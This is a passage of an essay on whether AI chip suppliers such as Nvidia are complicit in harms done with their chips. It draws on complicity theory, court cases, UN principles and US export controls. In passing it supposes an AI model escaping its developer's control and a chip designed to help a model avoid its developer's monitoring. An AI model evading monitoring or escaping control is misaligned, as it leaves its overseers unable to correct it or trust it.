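*R* is how responsible the helper is for their own act, which depends on how freely and knowingly they did it. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the helper contributed to it, and *S* is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they interact. A chipmaker that knows some of its chips reach fraudsters, and wishes they didn't, has an *S* of zero. Its blame for any one fraud is tiny because it contributed so little to it. But since *B* and *C* are multiplied, a supplier that provides a thousandth of the help toward one wrong deserves as much blame as a supplier that provides all the help toward a wrong a thousand times less bad.

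Being replaceable doesn't fully excuse the chipmaker. Katz imagines a measure that needs three votes to pass and gets four. None of the four voters was necessary, yet it would be odd to say that none of them helped pass it. In another example, ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, though ten rocks would have killed him. Katz argues that every thrower contributes to the death even though none makes a difference to it, and that the same is true of a customer who buys a slave-made dress from a shop with a million other buyers. But Katz accepts that such contributions are very small and, on their own, give the customer only a weak reason not to buy.

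The comparison is imperfect for chips because the rocks all hit the man, whereas if AMD refuses an order and Nvidia fills it, AMD's chips never run the model. AMD contributes only if it sells, but then its chips do run the model, whatever Nvidia would have done. On Lepora and Goodin's account, "someone else will sell it" may therefore reduce a seller's blame but can't remove it.

Christopher Kutz does not base accountability on whether a person made a causal difference. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and none changed the outcome much on his own. He holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because each intended to do his part in the raid. On this view, a supplier's responsibility depends on whether it has joined a project with its customer. Katz doubts that an ordinary purchase counts as joining a project,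 and a sale of standard chips through a distributor looks much the same. A chipmaker that plans its next design with an AI developer comes closer, but it has joined a project to build models, which is different from joining a fraud that a stranger later commits with a model.

Catholic moral theologians worked on a similar problem for centuries. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who held the ladder while his master climbed into a house to commit rape could plead fear of dismissal as an excuse. Alphonsus Liguori and later writers distinguished formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which the helper doesn't. In this tradition, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be right if the helper has a good enough reason. The reason has to be weightier the closer the help is to the wrong and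 the more the wrongdoer depends on that help. Selling the nails for the ladder is more remote from the wrong than holding it, so it requires a less weighty reason.

By this standard, a chipmaker is remote from a fraud committed with AI, because a cloud company, a developer and the fraudster all make decisions in between. The ordinary benefits of computing are reason enough to sell in that case. The chipmaker is closer to a loss of control over an AI system, because the developer itself might cause it, and closer still if the chipmaker supplies the developer directly. It also counts in a supplier's favour if the same help is available elsewhere, because the wrongdoer then depends less on that supplier. A sole supplier such as ASML would therefore need a better reason to sell than AMD would.

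### Sugar and morphine

Since the 1940s, American judges have distinguished between selling goods to someone who will use them illegally and joining that person's crime. Joseph Falcone, a dealer in Utica, New York, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar between March and September 1937 and sold them to three wholesale grocers. Bootleggers were using sugar to make spirits in illegal stills, and Falcone sold far more while the local stills were running. Prosecutors charged him and others with conspiracy, but the Second Circuit threw out the suppliers' convictions in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). According to LexPlug's study guide to the case, a seller of innocent goods who knows that the buyer will use them illegally is not guilty of conspiracy unless the seller also promotes the venture or has a stake in its outcome. The Supreme Court upheld the result later that year on the narrower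 ground that prosecutors hadn't proved the suppliers knew of any conspiracy.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town. According to PastPaperHero's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States, 319 U.S. 703 (1943)*, the company sent him 79,000 half-grain tablets between late 1937 and early 1940, or roughly 100 a day, each two to four times the standard dose. It advertised discounts for bulk orders. The company couldn't plead ignorance, because a federal narcotics agent had visited its offices in 1936 to warn that its drugs were reaching illegal buyers, according to the trial court's opinion on vLex. The officers had replied that they sold only to registered buyers who used the official order forms.

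The court inferred from the size, frequency and duration of the sales that the company intended to help Tate break the law. LexPlug's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* stresses that anyone could buy sugar for any reason, while the law restricted morphine because it was dangerous. A huge order of morphine was therefore much stronger evidence of a crime. The court also thought the company had a stake in Tate's business, since its profits from these orders depended on his illegal sales.

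A GPU sold within the United States resembles the sugar in *Falcone*, because it has many lawful uses and a large order is no sign of a crime. An advanced AI chip that needs an export licence is more like morphine, because the government has already identified a danger and told the seller which buyers to worry about.

### Zyklon B and mustard gas

Direct Sales was convicted of conspiracy, but courts that tried suppliers for war crimes placed more weight on what the supplier knew. Bruno Tesch helped develop Zyklon B, a gas for killing lice, and later ran a firm that supplied it to the Nazi death camps. In *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) blame him for continuing to supply the gas after he learned of the gassings, but not for helping develop it, because nobody could have foreseen then that the Nazis would use it for genocide. A British military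 court in Hamburg sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death in 1946.

The gas was still a general product. The firm sold it to fumigate ships and barracks, and the camps used some of it to kill lice. The court convicted Tesch anyway because it was satisfied that he knew the gas was also being used to kill prisoners. It acquitted a third defendant, the firm's technician Joachim Drosihn, because there was no evidence that he could have influenced or stopped the deliveries. An engineer at a chip company usually has no more control over sales than Drosihn did, but an executive who decides which orders to fill has the kind of control Tesch had.

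The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq well over a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile printers use this chemical, but it can also be turned in one step into mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces dropped on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. Dutch judges found that van Anraat had known what Iraq wanted the chemical for, and convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. An appeals court raised his sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009. But the courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that the Iraqi leadership meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. By that reasoning, a supplier has to know about the particular crime to be complicit in it, so a cloud company that knows a customer is running frauds on its GPUs isn't thereby complicit if the customer also secretly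 uses them to design a biological weapon.

### Platforms, guns and surveillance

Modern suppliers usually have so many customers that they know only in general terms that some misuse their products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any of their billions of other users, and that the algorithms had matched its posts to viewers in the same way as other content. The Court concluded that failing to remove more of the posts did not amount to consciously helping with the attack.

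The justices weighed help and intent together, so the less direct a supplier's help, the clearer its intent must be for it to be liable. They also left room for two exceptions, citing *Direct Sales*. A supplier might be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or if its goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounts to helping with a foreseeable attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico argued that gunmakers fell within such an exception because they knowingly supplied American dealers who sold guns to traffickers, declined to impose stricter rules on those dealers, and designed some models to appeal to the cartels. The Supreme Court ruled for the gunmakers in 2025, again unanimously. Mexico hadn't said which dealers were breaking the law or shown that the manufacturers, who mostly sell to wholesalers, treated lawbreaking dealers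 differently from honest ones. The court also noted that many law-abiding Americans buy military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names. Both rulings favour a company such as Nvidia, which sells the same chips on similar terms to good and bad customers. They would protect it less if it dealt with a particular customer it knew was breaking the law.

Members of the Falun Gong religious movement accused Cisco, which makes networking equipment, of helping the Chinese government to find, arrest and torture them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out their allegations in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Chinese engineers didn't have the expertise to build a nationwide surveillance system, so the Communist Party invited American companies to bid. Cisco allegedly promised to tailor its system to the campaign against Falun Gong and advertised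 it in Chinese brochures as useful for that purpose. Engineers working in the United States then built software that identified Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use. Cisco allegedly continued to support and upgrade the system from San Jose.

No court has established whether these allegations are true. On 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that American courts can't create new kinds of lawsuit for violations of international law, so they did not decide whether Cisco was complicit. The court also held that a separate law on torture allows suits against torturers but not against those who help them. The case could have settled whether a supplier must share the wrongdoer's purpose or need only know of it, but the justices declined to consider that question in their order taking the case.

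The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that such claims can no longer be effectively examined under federal law. That seems right for foreigners harmed by their own governments. But the ruling is about who may create a right to sue, and Congress could still create one. The ruling also does not morally excuse a supplier. If the allegations are true, Cisco knew the purpose, designed for it and was hard to replace, so it would be complicit on any of the philosophical accounts.

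### Chips in Russian missiles

A lawsuit in Texas addresses the position of chipmakers most directly. Five Ukrainians who were injured, or whose relatives died, in Russian missile and drone attacks have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser. Their claims rest on state law, so the *Cisco* ruling doesn't block them. They accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" about dealers who passed chips on to Russia and Iran, according to Curriden, a legal journalist in Texas.

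*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes a May hearing at which the lawyer for Texas Instruments said the Ukrainians had to show that a company's chips were in the missiles that hit them and had got there through the company's misconduct. He argued that nobody could tell whose chips had guided a particular strike, because investigators had found chips from many manufacturers in Russian weapons. The companies also said that Russia could buy many of the parts legally before 2022, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes* (2026). The Ukrainians' lawyers replied that courts routinely hold companies liable for foreseeable harm, and compared the chip companies to drug companies that ignored warning signs about opioid buyers. When the judge asked how he was to know what ordinary care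 would have been, their lawyer said he could rely on expert testimony and common sense.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July. He held that federal law didn't override the claims, but that the Ukrainians hadn't shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial cause of the harm and that the harm wouldn't have happened without it (Curriden, *Judge*, 2026). He let them try again (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026). They filed a new version, and the companies asked him in August to dismiss that too (Brewer, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*, 2026). At a hearing on 6 November, Fitzwater seemed to doubt that Texas law gives chipmakers any duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles (Brewer, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*, 2026).

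The requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's contribution is much stricter than Lepora and Goodin's condition. None of Katz's ten thousand rock throwers would be liable under it. It also favours suppliers whose products are easy to replace, and the more manufacturers have chips in a missile, the harder it is to sue any one of them.

Another group of Ukrainians has tried to avoid this problem by suing Ubiquiti, a New York company whose radio equipment links Russian drone operators to their commanders. DiCello Levitt (2026), the law firm that filed the suit in August, alleges that Ubiquiti could see from location data that its devices were operating in occupied Ukraine, and kept sending them software updates when it could have cut them off. The plaintiffs treat the equipment as part of the network behind all the attacks, rather than trying to trace a particular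 device to a particular injury (The Legal 500, *Corporate Human Rights Liability In U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, 2026). If that argument succeeds, it will matter more for cloud companies than for chipmakers. A cloud company knows which customer is using its servers and can end the contract, while a chipmaker that has sold a GPU through a distributor often can't identify the user or cut them off.

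### The UN Guiding Principles

A supplier that no court would hold liable may still fall short of what the United Nations expects of companies. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. They aren't legally binding, but many large companies have adopted them as policy. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm to people's rights. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

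| Involvement | What the company should do | Example for a chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop, and help put the harm right | It runs its own AI model to screen job applicants, and the model rejects women |
| It contributes to harm that others do | Stop its own part, use its influence over the others, and help put the harm right | Its engineers tune a server for a police force that they know is tracking dissidents |
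| Its product is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | Use its influence to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | A cloud company rents standard GPUs to the same police force |

A company that is linked to a harm can become a contributor to it. In 2017 the UN human rights office wrote that a bank which knows of a harm linked to its client and does nothing may eventually be contributing to it. A chipmaker could become a contributor in the same way if it kept filling a cloud company's repeat orders after learning about the police force.

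The Guiding Principles also rely heavily on influence, or "leverage". When chips are scarce, Nvidia decides whose order to fill first, so it can ask for conditions that a supplier of sugar could never get. A shortage therefore increases what Nvidia is expected to do under the principles. If Nvidia had plenty of stock and several competitors, a customer could ignore its conditions.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover potential harm as well as harm that has already happened. Under them, a company that can't deal with everything at once should begin with whatever would be most severe or impossible to reverse. That fits the fear of losing control of AI better than any of the court cases do. But the principles were written with recognisable violations in mind, such as forced labour, and they include no method for deciding how seriously to take a danger on which experts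 disagree.

### Nvidia and the developers it supplies

The court decisions depend on much the same four facts about a supplier: what it knew, whether it tailored the product to the wrongful use, whether it sold more than lawful use could explain, and whether it had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia's increasingly close ties to AI developers are relevant to all four.

Nvidia knows who many of the final users are. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and the companies said they would adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's future designs to Anthropic's workloads. Nvidia also knows that its customers consider their own work dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few suppliers have had such a warning from their buyers.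 But Tesch and van Anraat knew that their customers planned to kill people, whereas Nvidia's customers say they are trying to prevent the disaster they warn about.

The joint engineering tailors chips to a customer, but so far not to a harmful use. Contakes and Jashinsky's discussion of Louis Fieser, the chemist who invented napalm, helps show the difference. They rank seven imaginary projects, from burning the carcasses of infected livestock, through weapons for general military use, to bombs that spray fire at the height of a child. In their view, Fieser's wartime work moved steadily toward the harmful end, and he eventually helped develop bats that would carry firebombs into Japanese cities. A chip that fits Anthropic's models better than its predecessor did is more specialised but no closer to that end, because it benefits the models' lawful uses as much as their dangerous ones. A chip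 designed to help a model avoid its developer's monitoring would be much closer.

The size of an order is a less useful sign of misuse for chips than for morphine. A country doctor's patients need a limited number of tablets, but no one can say how many GPUs a developer legitimately needs, because so far developers have found a use for all they could get. An honest frontier developer would also place an enormous order. A large order is more suspicious when the buyer is a small trading company with no data centre, which may be planning to smuggle the chips.

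ANI (2026) reports that Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies on 25 October 2026, nearly as much as its revenue for the quarter. About $44.2 billion was in publicly listed companies and $65.5 billion was mainly in private ones. Not all of these companies develop AI, but Nvidia gains from the success of those that do, as well as from selling them GPUs.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia owns 2% of the developer. At 65 cents of operating profit per dollar of sales, Nvidia earns $6.5 billion from the chips whether or not the developer's next model is good. If the model raises the developer's value from $500 billion to $600 billion, Nvidia's shares in it gain another $2 billion. That gain is a stake in the outcome in the ordinary sense, and it gives Nvidia a reason to want the developer to move fast. But the judges in the morphine case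 had in mind a seller, Direct Sales, that profited from the crime itself, whereas a loss of control would presumably make Nvidia's shares in the developer worthless. A shareholder may also have some say in how carefully the developer works, and under the Guiding Principles more leverage means a greater duty to use it.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights for anyone to download. Owning it would change Nvidia's position more than the investments do. A seller of GPUs can't tell which models its chips will run, but the website's owner can see which models are on it and remove one. If researchers warned Nvidia about an uploaded model trained to write malware and Nvidia left it up, its position would be similar to that of Direct Sales after the narcotics agent's visit. *Twitter v. Taamneh* would protect Nvidia if it hosted the model like any other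 and knew only generally that some uploads were harmful. The case would offer much less protection if Nvidia knew about a particular model and promoted it.

### Harm that may be nobody's wrong

All these tests assume that somebody has done wrong and that the supplier helped. Misuse fits this assumption, since fraudsters and terrorists are wrongdoers. Military harm fits it less well, because people in Washington and Beijing disagree about whose army would be in the wrong. Loss of control may not fit it at all. If a developer follows the best known safety methods, outside experts approve its plans, and the model still escapes and does terrible damage, the developer may have done nothing wrong. Nvidia would then have no wrongdoing to be complicit in, even if the model couldn't have existed without its chips.

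A supplier can share responsibility for a developer's recklessness before any harm occurs. Giving car keys to a drunk person is wrong even if they get home safely, because creating the danger is itself wrong. Similarly, if a developer skips tests it knows it needs, a supplier who knows this and sends more chips is helping with something wrong at the time of delivery. Moral blame can arise much earlier than legal liability, since the Ukrainian plaintiffs couldn't get past the first stage of their case even with victims and missile fragments as evidence.

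But calling a developer reckless requires some view of how large the danger is, and Huang and Amodei disagree about that. Lepora and Goodin's conditions depend on what a supplier reasonably should believe, so Huang's confidence that AI poses no existential threat doesn't excuse Nvidia if it is unreasonable. It is hard to show that either man's belief is unreasonable, though, when so many well-informed people disagree. A supplier that takes the danger seriously and sells anyway is easier to blame than one that sincerely doesn't believe in it, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to investigate the danger.

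There is also the possibility that each developer acts reasonably and the result is still a disaster. Each might judge, correctly, that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Complicity then gives a supplier no reason to hold back, and what remains is the expected harm. By the rough estimate for an average engineer, ten years at a chip company bring AI forward by half a minute. If a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, half a minute is worth

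$$0.01 \times \frac{30\text{ seconds}}{31.6\text{ million seconds}} \times 8\text{ billion people} \approx 76$$

lives on average. If AI would instead end all deaths on the day it arrived, the same half-minute of delay would cost about 57. Both assumptions are extreme guesses. An engineer who accepts the first but not the second has a serious reason to quit, even if nobody at the company, or at any of its customers, has done anything wrong.

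## How governments decide which chips to restrict

A government can restrict a product without showing that its maker or anyone else has done something wrong. The United States restricts AI chips mainly through export licences, which are issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and has changed them many times since. Because American developers can still buy as many chips as they can afford, the controls address competition between countries but do little to reduce the risk that an American company will lose control of a model.

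### Speed, density and marketing

The bureau needed a definition that would cover AI chips whatever their makers called them. It relies on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

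MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, in theory, calculate *D* = *A* × *B* + *C* at most. Nvidia built Tensor Cores to do this calculation. The TPP formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula also multiplies by the numbers' length in bits to keep a chip from scoring higher just because it uses short ones. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with multiplications and additions already counted separately, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800.

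The 2022 rule also counted the speed of the links between chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chip designers responded by disabling links and cores to make slower versions for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from many small chips. If a designer cuts an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 16,000 into ten equal pieces, each piece has a TPP of only 1,600, but its density is still 20, far above the limit of 5.92. If the designer cuts it into eleven, each piece falls below 1,600 and escapes the rule, but the buyer has to connect eleven chips to replace one.

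The table shows what these limits meant for a sale to China in the February 2025 text, before any exceptions for particular chips.

| Performance | Chip for data centres | Other chip, such as a gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 and density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Free to export |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Free to export |
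| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | Free to export |

"Advance notice" means the exporter tells the bureau about the sale and waits up to 25 days to see whether officials object. Officials treat a chip as a data-centre chip if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, so two chips with the same circuits can fall into different columns because of how Nvidia advertises them.

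The most powerful gaming cards have come close enough to data-centre GPUs to test this distinction. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that the new rule covered the RTX 4090 as well as the A100 and H100, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. Nvidia then made a cut-down version for China, the RTX 4090D. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*, this card has 14,592 cores. That is about 11% fewer than the original, a difference a gamer would hardly notice.

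A more serious weakness is that TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and language models need fast memory for inference. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip for China, exposed this. It had fast memory, but its TPP of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside every row of the table. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that officials wrote the controls when inference was a small part of frontier development, which it no longer is.

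The limits also cover products that officials probably didn't have in mind. Some CPU makers now add matrix-multiplication units to their chips. CSET checked more than 900 chip products and found three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs that appeared to need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon CPUs that seemed to need advance notice. The bureau had not listed CPUs among its examples. CSET expected more CPUs to exceed the limits, and Intel and AMD to disable the matrix units in versions for China.

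A foundry works from other companies' designs, so it may not know what a chip is for. The bureau therefore tells foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance or if, for example, the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This means a foundry such as TSMC has to know about its customers as well as their designs.

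### Licences by destination

Whether a chip above the limits needs a licence depends on where it is going and who owns the buyer. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to sell these chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent company in China or another restricted country, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.

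In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

A country can move from one category to another for political reasons, without any change in the chips. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence (*News and Updates*, 2026). The bureau cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to invest in American data centres.

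An ordinary product can also be illegal to sell because of who is buying it. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36.2 million penalty for shipping about $72.4 million worth of sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. The sensors go into phones, watches and cars. Nobody had to show that the sensors were dangerous, because Huawei was on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organisations.

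### The H200 and sales to China

The same H200 became easier to export when US policy changed. Officials used to presume that they would refuse any application to sell it to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow such sales in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall within those limits. The limit on memory speed also corrects the omission that had helped the H20.

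An exporter can ship at most half as many of the chips to China as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to check who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, said the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

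Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but their government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland writes that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. In the quarter to October, Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, about 2% of its total revenue.

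### From the buyer to the user

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. In May 2025 the bureau warned exporters that a cloud company training models for Chinese customers might be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country.

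Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cloud company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule counts the combined computing power of data centres that operate as a single pool. It can't avoid the limit through a middleman either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the computing power still counts if a start-up in an allied country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

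The new rule also applies after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Japan that buys GPUs for Japanese customers needs permission for the new use if it later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. Data centres already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

American law exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank products, videos or posts. A Chinese shopping site can rent 2,000 H100s in Japan to recommend shoes if it uses them for nothing else and the supplier files a report with the bureau. If the site rents the same chips to train a chatbot, the supplier needs a licence. The law comes close to Huang's view that a GPU's use matters more than the GPU itself, but it makes the supplier responsible for finding out how the chips are used.

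The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the transactions are reported monthly. For the United Arab Emirates, exporters need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval.

### What a seller has to find out

Exporters break the data-centre rule only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, which could reward a company for not asking questions. The bureau tries to prevent this by requiring exporters to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. Exporters of AI chips therefore have a duty to learn the specifics, whereas courts were reluctant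 to blame gunmakers and social networks that knew about misuse only in general terms.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, has been investigated for possible violations of US export controls. Before November, Nvidia needed no licence to ship to a company in Singapore unless that company was buying for a restricted customer or had a parent in a restricted country. Now Nvidia would have to apply for a licence before shipping to a buyer like Megaspeed, and officials could ask who would use the chips before any left the United States.

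In early December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November, about the company's compliance with export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying earlier about what he knew of Nvidia's chips being diverted to China. It is hard to prove what an executive knew, but much easier to check whether a company asked for a data centre's records and what it received.

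### Three bills in the defence package

Congress is close to adding its own restrictions. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last required approval on the day of Huang's hearing. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package, but it has passed a version of the Act every year for half a century.

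The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Esposito and Sergi note that the version introduced in the House was modelled on Congress's oversight of arms sales. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block one by enacting a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or, to override a veto, two-thirds of both chambers, so Congress could seldom block a licence that the president was determined to approve. The bill is based on the assumption that a sufficiently powerful chip is dangerous in a rival's hands whatever the buyer says it is for, which is much closer to Amodei's nuclear comparison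 than to Huang's answer.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard. The bill relies on sellers being able to track their chips after delivery, which the maker of a generator can't do with its product. It also uses a chip's location as a clue to its user, which helps detect smuggling but not remote rental, because a GPU in Malaysia will report the same location whether the customer renting it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

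The Match Act would restrict the machines that make chips. As introduced in April, the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). Negotiators have since softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as ASML could service them with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Lithography machines are among the least specialised products in the supply chain, but the bill would restrict them because China can't easily get them elsewhere.

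A former congressman argues against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. He expects chip buyers to avoid American products too, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The precedent is a fair warning for American companies, but it is weaker for AI chips than for satellites as long as TSMC makes the best chips, because the United States can already stop it from making them for Huawei.

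A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House but isn't one of the three in the defence package. It would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips directly, whereas the November rule can regulate renting only indirectly, through exports and transfers of the chips.

### Laws for model developers

Laws about AI safety mostly regulate the companies that train models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold but requires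 reports within 72 hours.

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A developer needs about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach the Californian threshold, and a tenth as many to reach the European one. Under these laws, training compute determines which developers have duties, but the company that sold the GPUs has no duties under them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have extended responsibility further up the supply chain by requiring operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

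The two kinds of law also apply at very different scales. A foreign data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 750 H100s without triggering the November rule, and a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An American developer can own hundreds of times as many chips and have no obligations under California's law until it trains a large enough model.

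Training-compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a developer will need only about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today, and the American laws wouldn't apply to the new model. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would extend the laws to smaller developers.

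### Controls that would follow every chip

Some researchers want to control AI chips wherever they are, including in the United States, rather than only at the border. One proposal is to have each chip prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that its owner can't copy, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance *d* can't exceed

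$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time for the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 km from there. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and leaves it on another device in Singapore, so the key has to be very hard to remove from the chip.

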